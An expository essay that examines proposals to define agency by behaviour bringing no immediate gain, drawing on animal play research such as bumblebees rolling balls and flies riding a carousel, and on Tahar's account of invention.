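# Defining agency by behaviour that brings no immediate gain: the proposed criteria and their weaknesses

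## What the criterion says and the terms it needs

An agent is a system that acts rather than merely being acted on, and agency is the capacity that makes it one. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* reported in July 2026 that biologists share no definition of agency, with some finding it in every living thing and others only in humans. Some proposals define it by behaviour that brings a system no immediate gain, such as play, exploration and invention, in the hope of separating agents from things that merely pursue a target.

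A thermostat switches a boiler on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A bacterium swims, turns at random and swims again, and it drifts towards sugar because it turns less often while the concentration around it is rising. A kitten, fed and warm, chases a dead leaf across a yard.

The dial and the room's temperature fully explain what the thermostat does, and sugar explains the bacterium's swimming nearly as well. Nothing similar explains why the kitten chases the leaf. It can't eat the leaf and has no reason to fear it, and after catching it, the kitten lets go and starts again. Someone who thinks an agent must do more than serve a need might therefore call only the kitten an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* also uses a cat, to illustrate the difference between what animals do and what a fire does to a log. That cat is stalking a bird, which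 is food, whereas the proposals discussed here depend on behaviour that brings no immediate gain, like the kitten's play with the leaf.

### The terms

A *simple optimiser* is a system that uses a fixed rule to move some quantity towards a target. A thermostat is the clearest example. Whether a bacterium is also a simple optimiser depends on which definition of agency one accepts.

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose an action in each situation. The thermostat's policy is to turn the boiler on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and change nothing in between. The bacterium's policy is a set of probabilities that make it less likely to turn while the sugar is rising than while it is falling. Having a policy is no sign of agency, since anything that responds to its surroundings has one.

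A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of a system's behaviour, and an observer describes the system as maximising the total. For the thermostat, the reward could be minus the gap in degrees between the room and the setting, so a room two degrees too cold scores −2 and a room at the setting scores 0. The observer uses this function because the thermostat behaves as if it were maximising the total, even though no such number exists inside the device.

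The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. If the factor is γ and the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Suppose chasing leaves today helps the kitten catch a mouse in a hundred days. That mouse is worth about 0.00003 of a mouse today if the factor is 0.9 per day, and about 0.37 if it is 0.99. The same chase therefore looks pointless with the first factor and worthwhile with the second.

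*Exploration* is action that yields information but forgoes the best known reward. A kitten explores when it leaves a full bowl to look behind the refrigerator. A bandit algorithm is a program that repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it has to discover, and it explores when it tries an option that has given poor rewards so far. Basic bandit algorithms do this by a fixed rule, so anyone who wants to use exploration to distinguish agents from other systems has to explain how the kitten's exploration differs from the program's.

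### Four choices

An *immediate gain* is a benefit, such as food, safety or reward, that an action brings within a stated short time. Take a record of what a system does and strike out whatever immediate gain accounts for. What is left is the *unexplained remainder*. In its general form, the criterion counts a system as an agent if its unexplained remainder meets some further condition. Nobody can apply that until they have settled four things:

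1. which gains go on the list;
2. how long "immediate" lasts;
3. how one decides that a gain explains an action;
4. what further condition the remainder must meet.

Chasing the leaf brings the kitten no gain if the list holds only food, warmth and safety. But in *Homo Ludens*, a study of play, the Dutch historian Huizinga (1949) held that children and animals play because they enjoy it. If enjoyment is on the list, the chase brings an immediate gain and leaves no remainder. A version of the criterion that relies on play therefore has to keep pleasure off the list and give a reason for doing so. The thermostat presents the opposite problem, because a warm room does it no good. If the list holds only benefits to the system itself, everything the thermostat does is remainder. To get the expected answer, one must count closeness to the set temperature as the thermostat's gain, although the benefit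 goes to the people in the room.

The criterion also needs a time limit for what counts as immediate gain. A boiler takes time to warm a room, so the click of the thermostat brings no gain within a second but does within an hour. The kitten's chase after leaves brings no gain within an hour, but it may within a year if the practice helps the kitten catch mice. The limit therefore has to be long enough to include the warming of the room and short enough to exclude the later benefits of practice. The philosopher of science Tahar (2023), in *Agency, Inventiveness, and Animal Play*, requires only that play have no obvious short-term benefit, which leaves open whether it has a long-term one.

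What it takes for a gain to *explain* an action is harder to settle. The standard might be that the gain regularly follows the action, that the action stops when the gain no longer comes, or that ancestors which behaved this way left more offspring. On the first two standards, no listed gain explains the leaf chase. On the third, one may well explain it, since chasing small moving things probably helped the ancestors of an animal that hunts them. The second standard also implies that no gain explains what a thermostat does, because a thermostat in a cold room keeps calling for heat indefinitely if the boiler is disconnected. Hardly anyone would see agency in that, because a fixed rule explains it. But explanation by a rule is different from explanation by a gain, and once it is allowed, a sceptic can ask whether a sufficiently complicated rule explains the kitten's behaviour as well.

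The remainder has to meet a further condition because behaviour that no gain explains is easy to find. A thermostat with a worn contact chatters, for example, and the chatter is only noise. The proposals differ on what the condition should be. Some require play by the standards of ethologists (biologists who study behaviour), of which Gordon Burghardt's five criteria are the best known. Tahar requires behaviour from outside the animal's known repertoire. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have proposed measures of learning or control. The leaf chase is a good candidate for play but a weak one for invention, because chasing small moving things is among the most typical kitten behaviours. A working thermostat has no remainder to examine, provided the earlier choices were made in the way that counts against it, and the chatter of a broken one meets none of these conditions.

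The kitten passes and the thermostat fails only under some combinations of the four choices. A non-agent that passes is a *false positive*, and an agent that fails is a *false negative*. A kitten that spent the day too frightened to play would be a false negative for any version of the criterion that relies on play alone.

### Why not simply ask about goals?

The more familiar way to define an agent is by its goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception ties action to intention, and a standard theory explains intention in terms of causation by the agent's mental states and events. This fits adult humans, but Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. Two well-known accounts therefore set a lower threshold for agency, and the interest in gainless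 behaviour is partly a reaction to where they set it.

The more biological of them is by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), who set three conditions.

*Individuality* means that the system separates itself from its surroundings, so an observer does not have to decide where it ends. A living cell does this by continually producing its own parts and membrane. Gas in a container does not, because the container holds it together.

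*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of what passes between it and its environment. The system's state S and the environment's state E each change in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. This mutual dependence is symmetric. The asymmetry arises when the system itself changes one of those conditions, p, over a period T, so that Δp = H_T(S). For example, a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move almost identically in the air, but the diver had just used their muscles to change the conditions from standing on rock to free fall.

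*Normativity* means that the system regulates the interaction by a norm of its own, so it can succeed or fail. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they are not actions because no norm governs them.

A bacterium that swims towards what its metabolism needs meets all three conditions, and Barandiaran and colleagues class it as an agent. The kitten they discuss is being warmed by its mother, and it is not an agent in that interaction because the mother is the active party. They exclude the thermostat because they refuse to treat optimisation of an externally fixed function as a model of agency. Chasing the leaf is harder to classify. Their definition applies to one interaction at a time, and it requires that what the system changes should help to maintain some of the processes that make it up. They allow that these processes may include habits and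 patterns of brain activity as well as metabolism, and a defender could use this to count the chase as agency. Still, they look for agency in behaviour that keeps the system going, which is very nearly the behaviour that the gainless criterion excludes. Barandiaran has kept to the broad view, and *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) places purposive systems on a line from the protocell to the human being.

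The other account, which Dennett (1981) gives in *True Believers*, starts from prediction. To take what he calls the *intentional stance*, one treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. If this method yields many reliable predictions of a thing's behaviour, then on this account the thing has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. The method works on people, on clams and, to some extent, on a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder.

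Dennett himself raises the objection that the lectern in his lecture room could pass for a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replies that the stance correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we could already predict that without it. He calls the thermostat a degenerate case because the same mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "beliefs" are hardly about heat. As senses and abilities are added, the device fits fewer other settings, until it makes sense to say that it has beliefs about the room it is in. This is a persuasive account of how thermostats differ from people, but it makes the difference a matter of degree and gives no threshold. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, accepts this consequence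 and treats the attribution of agency as a choice of modelling strategy that is good where it predicts well.

Critics of goal-based accounts of agency complain that these accounts count too many things as agents and that goals cannot be observed. Tahar connects the two complaints, arguing that goal-directedness can be ascribed to every organism because it is invisible. She adds that such accounts lead to a regress. If natural selection gave organisms their goals, it must have acted on earlier organisms that struggled to survive, and those would have needed goals too. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, in *Biological agency* (2025), argue against ascribing self-determined goals to all organisms, with or without a nervous system. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that the claim is untestable except in subjects that can report on their own minds. Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work they criticise,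 replied that she means nothing psychological by agency and that its presence in all living things is a testable hypothesis.

These complaints apply to some definitions more than others. Barandiaran and colleagues define a norm as a condition on which the system's continued existence depends, and one can look for such conditions in its chemistry, though they concede that how a system can be sensitive to its own norms needs further work. Counting the bacterium as an agent is a fault only for someone already convinced that it isn't one. The complaint that goals are invisible doesn't apply to Dennett, since he claims only that the predictions succeed, but the complaint that the definition is too broad does.

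Gainless behaviour is an appealing criterion because researchers can observe it. They can film a kitten chasing a leaf and check that it ate nothing. But the criterion still depends on goals, because saying that the chase brought no gain requires a list of what is good for kittens, which is a theory of their interests. Dennett includes entertainment alongside food and comfort among the basic desires that we ascribe to people. If entertainment counts as a basic desire, one can easily predict play from the intentional stance. The criterion does, however, replace a question about hidden purposes with one about food, danger and time, most of which an observer can measure.

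### From play to agency

The criterion has no canonical statement, only a family of proposals that differ on the four choices and often have different purposes. Even a single author may vary it. In another paper, Tahar bases agency on individuality, playful flexibility and memory together, and treats inventiveness as one form of agency alongside autonomous organisation and goal-directed choice.

The criteria that start from play also involve two separate steps, first establishing that an animal is playing and then concluding that it is an agent. Ethologists have taken great care in recognising play, but a reader can accept all their results without drawing any conclusion about agency.

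Huizinga wrote in a book first published in 1938 that "Animals play, so they must be more than merely mechanical things." He complained that every biological theory of play assumes that play must serve some other purpose. He argued that nature could have provided exercise or the release of energy through purely mechanical reactions, but instead provided play, with its tension and fun. In his view, play would be superfluous in a world wholly determined by blind forces.

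Even if play would be superfluous in a wholly mechanical world, that does not show that such a world could not contain it. Mechanisms often do superfluous things, as the thermostat with no boiler shows. Huizinga must also assume that nothing merely mechanical can play, and watching an animal play cannot establish that. Imagine a mechanical toy cat that chases leaves. One person may deny that it is playing, while another may grant that it plays but deny that it is an agent. Closer observation of the toy might persuade the first person, but the second already accepts everything that observation could show.

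## Play as the test: how ethologists recognise it

Before play can count as evidence of agency, researchers have to distinguish it from behaviour that only looks like play. They most often cite five criteria from Gordon Burghardt's book *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005). The criteria apply to any species, and a behaviour has to meet all five, though according to *Defining and Recognizing Play* it needs to meet each one in only one respect.

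Specialists do not agree on these rules. *Creating a common terminology for play behavior to increase cross-disciplinary research* (Miller, 2017) collected definitions from 16 researchers on human and animal play and found 17 different characteristics in them. The most common, that play is rewarding, appeared in 11 definitions. Only eight of the 16 mentioned a lack of immediate benefit, the feature that makes play interesting as a test of agency.

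### The five criteria

*Incomplete function* means that the behaviour is "not fully functional in the form or context in which it is expressed", in Burghardt's words, quoted by Miller. The observer records whether the animal eats, mates, finds shelter or escapes from something as an immediate result. The criterion excludes ordinary foraging, courtship and flight. Of the five criteria, it is the closest to behaviour that brings no immediate gain. The kitten chasing a leaf meets it because the leaf is not food.

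Under *spontaneity or reward*, the behaviour may be spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or done for its own sake. An observer can record whether the animal starts without prompting, returns to the behaviour, and prefers places where it has done it before. The criterion is meant to exclude movements that something else forces on the animal and tricks it performs for an external reward, as when a sea lion balances a ball only while its trainer is holding a bucket of fish.

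*Modified form* means that the behaviour differs from its serious version in structure or timing. It may be incomplete, exaggerated, awkward or early for the animal's age, or the animal may change the order of the movements or aim them at something unusual. To judge this, the observer needs a good description of the serious version. The criterion distinguishes play from failed attempts at serious behaviour. A cat that stalks a bird and misses gains nothing, but it does not count as playing under this criterion because it hunted in the usual way.

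*Flexible repetition* means that the animal performs the behaviour many times, in a similar but not rigid form, during at least part of its development. The observer counts the repetitions and measures how much they vary. This criterion excludes one-off accidents and the fixed pacing of some caged animals, which hardly varies.

*Relaxation* means that the animal begins the behaviour when it is well fed, healthy and free from stress, with no strong competing need to eat, mate or watch for predators. The observer records the food supply, the animal's health and any recent threat. This criterion is meant to exclude functionless behaviour caused by stress. Miller notes that the psychologist Angeline Lillard has questioned it for human play, while judging Burghardt's set of criteria one of the most useful available. Six of Miller's 16 definitions mentioned good welfare, all from people who study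 animals.

The thermostat shows why one criterion would not be enough. With no boiler attached, it still clicks in a cold room but warms nothing, so it meets the criterion of incomplete function. It fails the criterion of modified form, because it makes the same click when the boiler works. A worn contact chatters repeatedly and irregularly, but nothing suggests that chattering is rewarding for the device.

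An observer can judge function, form and repetition largely from film, but has to infer reward and relaxation. *Social object play between captive bottlenose and Risso's dolphins* says it is somewhat difficult to show that animals meet all the criteria, and treats play as the obvious explanation when a creative behaviour appears to serve no particular purpose. That inference is risky because the observer may have missed a purpose. Two recent insect studies did not rely on it.

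### Bumblebees that roll balls

Researchers training bumblebees to roll balls for a reward noticed that bees also rolled balls that earned them nothing. The balls lay in a tunnel between the nest and the food, with enough room to walk round them. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) followed this up with three experiments and argued, one criterion at a time, that the rolling was play.

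In the first experiment, the researchers connected a nest to an arena where a clear path led to sugar solution and pollen. Nine wooden balls lay on each side of the path, free to roll on one side and glued to the floor on the other. The researchers filmed 45 bees of known age and sex for three hours a day over 18 days. They counted a roll only if the bee approached the ball head-on, climbed onto it and turned it along the floor for at least 0.4 seconds, so that stumbling against a ball would not count.

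The bees rolled balls 910 times, with individual totals ranging from 1 to 117, and 37 of the 45 rolled balls on at least one further day after they had fed in the arena. The fixed balls controlled for everything about the balls except their movement. Before their first roll, the bees had entered the two areas about equally often, 118 times on the movable side and 99 on the fixed side. Afterwards, they entered the movable side 1,467 times and the fixed side 952 times.

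To establish incomplete function, Galpayage Dona and colleagues had to rule out possible uses for the rolling. One was getting food, but the bees never extended their tongues to the balls or bit them, and rolling peaked at a younger age than foraging. Another was tidying, since bumblebees remove debris from their nests. But the balls lay well outside the nest, and the bees rolled them in various directions, including towards the path, and often kept rolling after reaching a wall.

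The evidence that ball rolling is not mating behaviour is stronger, because mating did take place in the arena and the researchers could compare it with rolling. They saw 16 mating attempts, all with real females. Males touched the movable balls 528 times and rolled them in 330 of those cases, without once everting their genitals.

Form is harder to assess. Bumblebees don't turn objects over when handling flowers, and they did not get faster at rolling balls, as they do at handling flowers. But a bee wraps itself partly round the ball, much as it does when mating or stinging, and then omits the final movements. Burghardt lists this omission as a mark of play, but a mating reflex that the ball triggered only weakly might look the same. Such a reflex can't fully explain the behaviour, since females rolled balls too, though males did so for longer (4.8 seconds on average against 1.7).

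Flexible repetition is the simplest criterion to check here. Single rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds, covered 2 to 601 millimetres, and varied widely even for the same bee.

Rolling in the first experiment rose and then fell as the bees grew older, which could have been because of their age or because the balls were no longer new to them. The second experiment separated the two explanations by giving balls to bees of different ages at the same time. Of 13 bees at most three days old at the start, 11 rolled balls, and the group averaged 11 rolls per bee. Of 33 bees over ten days old, 14 did, and the group averaged four. Play in many young mammals also rises and then falls, although none of Burghardt's criteria requires this pattern.

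The third experiment tested whether bees found the balls rewarding. For two days, 42 bees reached their food through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow. Half of them found movable balls in the yellow chamber and nothing in the blue one, and the other half found the reverse. Each bee then chose between the two colours, with both chambers empty and baffles hiding the interior. The bees tended to prefer yellow, but they also tended to prefer the colour where they had found balls. By the published estimate, the odds of choosing a colour were about five times higher if it had been paired with balls, with a margin of error that runs from a slight increase to a more than twentyfold one.

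Researchers have used the same method to show that rats find social play rewarding. The bee experiment compared a chamber with balls to a bare one, so the bees might have liked having objects around them, whether or not the objects rolled. The first experiment makes this less likely, since bees there came to prefer movable balls to fixed ones, but no single experiment isolates the reward of rolling.

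To meet the relaxation criterion, Galpayage Dona and colleagues kept food available, left the bees unhandled during the experiments and did not isolate them, but they did not measure relaxation itself. They saw neither the sluggishness of starving bees nor the buzzing of threatened ones. These precautions are reasonable, because hunger, handling and the smell of predators all reduce play in rodents. But they admit that the bees may have rolled balls because the laboratory gave them too little else to do. Bored bees may not be relaxed, and nobody has yet established whether bumblebees do anything similar in the wild.

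### Flies that ride a carousel

Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025), in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, gave fruit flies a small spinning platform that they could walk onto or stay off. The researchers placed 190 individual flies in arenas under a glass dome about a centimetre high and filmed them for 3 to 14 days, while software tracked their positions (Leipzig University, 2025). They needed long recordings because they could not train or prompt the flies and had to wait for them to act.

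Many flies avoided the carousel, but others came back repeatedly and stayed for long periods. An average over all the flies would have hidden this division. The division is also hard to interpret, because in any large group that wanders at random, some individuals will spend more time in a given spot than others.

Two features of the study help with that problem. The dome was too low for flies to fly onto the platform, so the researchers could tell a fly that walked on from one that landed there in an uncoordinated jump. The flies that kept returning rarely arrived by accident in this way. The researchers also ran two carousels that turned alternately, and flies moved to whichever was spinning, whereas a fly that merely liked one part of the arena would have stayed there.

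The study's best evidence is therefore that the behaviour is voluntary and repeated. It infers reward from the same visits, whereas the bee study measured reward separately, using coloured chambers. The laboratory aimed to keep the animals free of stress through their housing. Riding a turntable is plausibly not fully functional, because it yields no food or mate, but this argument relies more on what a carousel is than on a comparison with other possible uses, such as the bee researchers made.

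Triphan and colleagues use a looser version of the criterion on form, which requires the activity to be "non-ethotypical", meaning that it is not part of the species' normal behaviour. Burghardt's version compares play with a serious counterpart, as one can compare a kitten's pounce on a leaf with a cat's pounce on a mouse. Being spun round has no obvious serious counterpart.

Riding a carousel also fits awkwardly with the idea that an agent acts rather than merely being acted on, because the platform moves the fly. The fly gets on, stays on and changes platforms when the motion switches to the other one. Similarly, gravity moves the diver in the previous section, but only after the diver jumps. If there is agency in the fly's behaviour, it would have to be in how the fly controls its exposure to the motion.

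### Whether play pays later

If a kitten becomes a better hunter by chasing leaves, a critic can say that play differs from hunting only in how long the animal waits for its reward. This is the main objection to treating incomplete function as a sign of agency.

Both insect studies offer hypotheses about how the behaviour might bring a later benefit. Bumblebees need practice to extract nectar quickly, and Galpayage Dona and colleagues point out that bees rolled balls most at three to seven days old, while the brain regions that process sensory information and form memories are most plastic during the first week. Triphan and colleagues propose that a fly on a carousel receives movement it did not produce, which could help its brain build a better model of its own body. The project page for the fly work, Leipzig University's *voluntary passive movement and its ethological relevance*, lists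 a test of whether males given access to a carousel do better in competitive courtship.

Studies of wild mammals have looked for later benefits of play, with mixed results. Robert and Johanna Fagen followed brown bear cubs in Alaska and reported that those that played more were more likely to survive. Scott Nunes and colleagues linked play in young ground squirrels to improved motor skills.

Lynda Sharpe looked for benefits of play in meerkats and did not find them. According to her thesis, *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, play fighting did not make a meerkat a better fighter later on. Nor did play reduce aggression between playmates or tie animals more closely to their group. Young meerkats played no more with the companions they later left the group with than with comparable animals. Yet play used energy, and they adjusted how much they played to how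 much they had eaten.

That last finding is a reason to be cautious about the bear and squirrel results. If well-fed animals play more and also survive and move better, play will correlate with success even if it contributes nothing. Researchers can try to control for food and health, but they can't be sure they have controlled for everything. Sharpe's negative results are easier to interpret. They count against the benefits she examined in meerkats, though play might still help meerkats in other ways, and they provide little evidence about bears.

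An experiment would settle more, but it is hard to see how to run one. A meerkat researcher wrote in Natural History that there was no way to stop a wild meerkat from playing just to see what happened. In captivity, investigators have found that they can't keep young mammals from playing without disrupting their lives so much that any later difference is impossible to interpret. In 2017, Miller still described the evidence for long-term evolutionary benefits of play as lacking, and only two of the 16 definitions he collected mentioned such benefits.

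Burghardt's criteria apply whether or not play has a delayed benefit. Even if the bear finding is right and wrestling helps cubs survive, the wrestling is not fully functional in the context where it occurs, because at the time it neither feeds the cubs nor drives off a rival.

"Useless" is a much stronger word, because it covers the animal's whole life and every possible benefit. Observation can refute it by finding one benefit but can never confirm it, and Sharpe did not confirm it despite testing one hypothesis after another. Burghardt's version is also less strict because it includes the word "fully". Galpayage Dona and colleagues note that play can reduce stress in primates in the short term. Under Burghardt's version, an activity that calms an animal but doesn't feed or protect it can still qualify as play.

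Incomplete function is still a sound way to recognise play despite this objection, because the criterion does not rule out later benefits. But this makes it harder to infer agency from play, since a behaviour can fully meet the criterion and still exist only because natural selection favoured practice. Whether agency explains anything further depends on the time limit and the standard of explanation one chooses, and the ethologists' criteria specify neither.

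### From play to agency

Bumblebees, kittens and some flies may really play, and Tahar gives the most developed argument for why that would matter to agency. She starts from a tradition in European philosophy that holds that animals respond to a limited set of stimuli with a limited set of meanings, while only humans can step back from what is in front of them and consider other possibilities. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty illustrated this human capacity with Schneider, a patient wounded by a shell, who could no longer play-act because he could not enter an imaginary situation without turning it into a real one.

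Tahar applies the same reasoning to animals. If a creature can't play without this distance from its surroundings, then a creature that plays must have it. Play reveals a gap between perceiving something and acting on it. She regards that gap as a precondition of invention, and in her account agency consists of invention.

She argues that a cat chasing its own tail treats it as prey without mistaking it for prey. When the cat catches and bites its tail, it most probably feels that it is biting itself, yet it keeps playing. Hyenas that play at fighting can signal to each other that the fight is not real.

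The reasoning is valid, but it depends heavily on its premise. Schneider's case concerns play-acting, in which a person knowingly takes up an imaginary situation. The dispute is over whether a kitten playing with a leaf does anything of that sort, and one injured man's loss of play-acting cannot show that all play requires the ability he lost.

A rival account of the kitten involves no gap. It holds that natural selection made kittens pounce on any small moving thing whenever they are fed and safe, because kittens that practised became better hunters. The leaf would then trigger the pounce as directly as a mouse does, and biting the tail would not end the chase because only eating would. This kitten would still meet all of Burghardt's criteria. It gains nothing at the time, finds pouncing rewarding, omits the killing bite, varies its movements because leaves move in varied ways, and pounces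 only when relaxed. Ethologists could watch the kitten for years and agree that it plays, yet still not know whether Tahar's account or the rival one is correct.

Signals like those of the hyenas are more promising evidence of agency. An animal that marks a bite as playful is acting to influence how its partner responds, and a low threshold for biting would not by itself produce that. But solitary play has no partner to signal to, so this evidence is missing for the leaf, the tail, the balls and the carousel. Where such signals do exist, the evidence for agency comes from how the animal manages another animal's response, which it could equally do in a hunt or a real fight, so the absence of immediate gain adds little.

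Burghardt's wording can also make the test circular. His criterion of spontaneity or reward includes "voluntary" and "intentional" among its alternatives. An observer who must establish that a behaviour is intentional before calling it play can't then use the play as evidence of agency. The observer can avoid this problem by relying on "rewarding" instead, as the list permits, but showing that a behaviour is rewarding establishes much less than showing that it is intentional. The bee study counts contact with the ball as intentional if the bee approaches in line with the ball and touches it for at least 0.4 seconds. This definition rules out accidental contact but not a reflex.

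Relying on reward again raises the question of whether enjoyment counts as a gain. Evidence from the coloured chambers that bees find rolling rewarding is also evidence that rolling gives the bee something straight away. Burghardt's criteria are consistent, because incomplete function concerns survival and reward concerns what keeps the animal playing. But anyone who defines agency by behaviour without immediate gain has to explain why a reward from rolling should count differently from a reward from sugar, when both can teach a bee to prefer a colour.

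A defender of play can answer part of this. If natural selection produced play as a form of practice, that does not show that a playing animal is no agent, just as the evolution of eyes does not show that animals can't see. A capacity to act would presumably have evolved by selection too. Finding the neural mechanism behind the behaviour would be no more decisive. Harvard University reports that fruit flies learned the properties of balls by handling them. Huetteroth (2025) notes in *Object learning* that the flies came to prefer balls that stayed still, the opposite of what the bees preferred. According to Harvard, silencing one type of neuron weakened the flies' learned preferences, but human choices also change when the neurons involved stop working.

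So the practice hypothesis leaves agency possible but removes most of play's value as evidence for it. Play still shows that something other than present need can move the animal. Bees with sugar and pollen available left a clear path to roll balls, and many did so day after day. A device that regulates one quantity does nothing similar. But the difference may be only that the bee finds more things rewarding, which is not an obvious reason to call the bee an agent and the device not.

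### Animals that do not play

If play is necessary for agency, every animal that never plays is a non-agent. But not having seen a species play is weak evidence that it doesn't. Burghardt (2010) notes in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain* that most research has dealt with mammals, particularly rodents, carnivores and primates, although play has been recorded in a wide range of other vertebrates and even in invertebrates. Miller's examples include crocodilians, a cichlid fish, octopuses, and geckos observed during a space experiment. No one had systematically examined whether insects play with objects until researchers gave bumblebees balls in the 2022 study, so an earlier list of animals that do not play would have wrongly included bees.

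The problem is worse when the test is applied to individual animals. In the second bee experiment, 19 of the 33 older bees never rolled a ball. Bees of that age do most of the foraging and have learned to work flowers quickly. If each bee had to pass the test individually, a three-day-old that rolls balls would count as an agent, but an experienced forager from the same nest that never rolls one would not. The flies that stayed off the carousel would also fail, as would a meerkat while it was hungry.

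The obvious fix is to test the species, or the individual over its whole life, and to count a single clear case of play as enough. Play would then be evidence of agency, but its absence would be only very weak evidence against it. This is a sensible way to use the evidence, but it means giving up the claim that agency *is* the capacity for behaviour of this kind, unless one is willing to credit animals with a capacity they may never exercise.

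Even a perfect search for play would leave one kind of false negative. Play requires relaxation, so an animal that is never safe enough may never play, whatever it is capable of. The same requirement excludes everything an animal does under pressure. A person who finds one exit of a burning building blocked and turns round to try another is clearly exercising agency, but is not playing.

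## New and unpredictable behaviour as the test

Tahar uses play to show that some animals are capable of invention, but her definition of agency rests on invention itself. She developed it against the view of Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology who holds that organisms are agents because they have purposes and choose the most suitable response from a repertoire. Tahar thinks this leaves the organism very little to do, since natural selection has already supplied both the purposes and the options. In her definition, an organism is an agent if and only if it shows behaviour that meets these conditions:

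- *Trigger*: the cause that sets off the behaviour lies in the organism. A running deer causes its own movements, but a deer that drops into a hunter's trap does not cause its fall.
- *Novelty*: the behaviour falls outside the known repertoire, meaning what observers have already recorded for the individual and its group.
- *Form*: neither genes alone nor genes interacting with the environment explain the shape of the behaviour. The explanation has to mention this particular organism and its own relationship with its surroundings.

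An organism can be an agent without affecting evolution. Tahar calls an organism an *evolutionary agent* if its new behaviour also changes ecological conditions and selective pressures. Her clearest case is the Mauritius kestrel, which used to nest in tree holes. After people introduced macaques to the island, so many nests failed that only two pairs of kestrels remained. One pair then nested on a cliff, where the macaques were no threat. Many kestrels have since nested on cliffs, and the population has partly recovered.

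### Why Tahar drops goals

Tahar leaves goals out of the definition because, she argues, nobody can observe them and they lead to a regress between goals and natural selection. She thinks biologists who start from goals reason backwards, because they attribute a goal to an animal and then try to explain it, instead of starting from the activities they can observe.

Inventions can at least be observed. In response to the regress, Tahar grants that selection may have produced the capacity to invent. But she argues that selection cannot have produced an animal's particular inventions, because an invention is by definition at odds with what the group already did.

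A defender of goals can similarly argue that selection may have given cats an interest in birds but did not determine the route this cat takes round this hedge. Tahar anticipates the objection and replies that the cat determines only how it carries out a behaviour from an existing list, whereas an inventor changes the list. This difference makes invention the larger contribution, but it doesn't show that the cat contributes nothing.

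The regress is also less serious than it seems, because selection does not require a purpose. It requires things that vary, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies, and replicating molecules can do all of that. The better reason for preferring inventions to goals is therefore that observers can see inventions, though the strength of this reason depends on whether observers can recognise them.

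### Invention, innovation and gain

Tahar defines an *invention* as a behaviour that neither the individual nor its group has shown before, or a familiar behaviour in a situation where nobody has observed it before. An *innovation* is an invention that has spread through the population and changed how its members do things. Perry, Carter and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in *Not by transmission alone* (2021), but they warn that animal researchers often call both innovations.

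Some researchers also require an invention to be useful. Huebner and Fichtel (2015), in *Innovation and behavioral flexibility in wild redfronted lemurs (Eulemur rufifrons)*, cite an older definition by Hans Kummer and Jane Goodall that requires an innovation to solve a problem. Perry and colleagues reject the requirement because neither the animal nor the observer can know the value of a new behaviour when it first appears. Some capuchin monkeys, for example, put their fingers in each other's eye sockets. An observer who saw this once would probably record it as a mistake, but in some groups it has become a way of testing a bond. Without the usefulness requirement, behaviour that brings no gain can count as invention.

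Tahar's best-known examples do bring gains, though. In 1921, blue tits in Swaythling, near Southampton, began opening milk bottles on doorsteps and drinking the cream. By 1949, observers had reported the habit from hundreds of places in England, Wales and Ireland, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013).

On the Japanese island of Koshima, researchers left sweet potatoes on the beach to bring macaques into view, and the macaques brushed off the sand and ate them. In September 1953, an 18-month-old female called Imo started washing hers in water. Her mother and a young male began doing the same that year, but the habit spread slowly, mostly among young monkeys. *Innovation in the 21st century* reports that 74% of the monkeys were washing their sweet potatoes by 1962.

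Some green herons drop objects onto the water, and fish swim up to them, where the herons can catch the fish more easily. In a much odder example from 1987, observers in Puget Sound saw a female killer whale carrying a dead salmon on her head. Whales in several neighbouring pods soon did the same, but the habit later disappeared.

The tits, the macaques and the herons all get food, or better food, within moments. This gain fully explains their behaviour, so these cases don't meet the criterion of behaviour without immediate gain. Only the whales seem to have done something new without gaining from it, and even then an observer may have missed a benefit, perhaps a social one.

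| | Brings an immediate gain | Brings no obvious immediate gain |
|---|---|---|
| **New to the group** | Tits opening bottles, macaques washing potatoes, herons using lures | Killer whales carrying dead salmon |
| **Already in the repertoire** | A cat stalking a bird | A kitten chasing a leaf |

Novelty and absence of gain are therefore separate criteria, and anyone proposing a theory of agency has to say which one they rely on. Much play brings no immediate gain but is not new. Tahar explicitly excludes behaviour that is part of a juvenile's normal development, so chasing leaves does not make a kitten an agent under her definition.

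Tahar's claim about play is more modest. She thinks play displays a precondition of invention and may also train animals to invent, because a safe animal can try new movements at little risk. For example, many whales and dolphins blow bubbles in play, and humpback whales use bubbles to hunt in groups. The biologists Patrick Bateson and Gordon Burghardt have suggested that the hunting technique began as play. Nobody has confirmed this, and Tahar lists as an open question whether the animals that play most also invent most.

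### How long to watch, and how closely

To tell that a behaviour is new, an observer needs a record of what the animals did before. Tahar accepts that detecting inventions takes long-term monitoring, but a more basic problem than the labour is that a shorter record makes more behaviour look new.

The killer whales are a good example. *Mortality risk and social network position in resident killer whales* dates the annual photographic census of the southern residents to 1976. By 1987, researchers had about eleven years of records on animals that can live for many decades, and a census mainly shows which whales are alive. An older whale might have carried salmon in the 1950s without anyone recording it.

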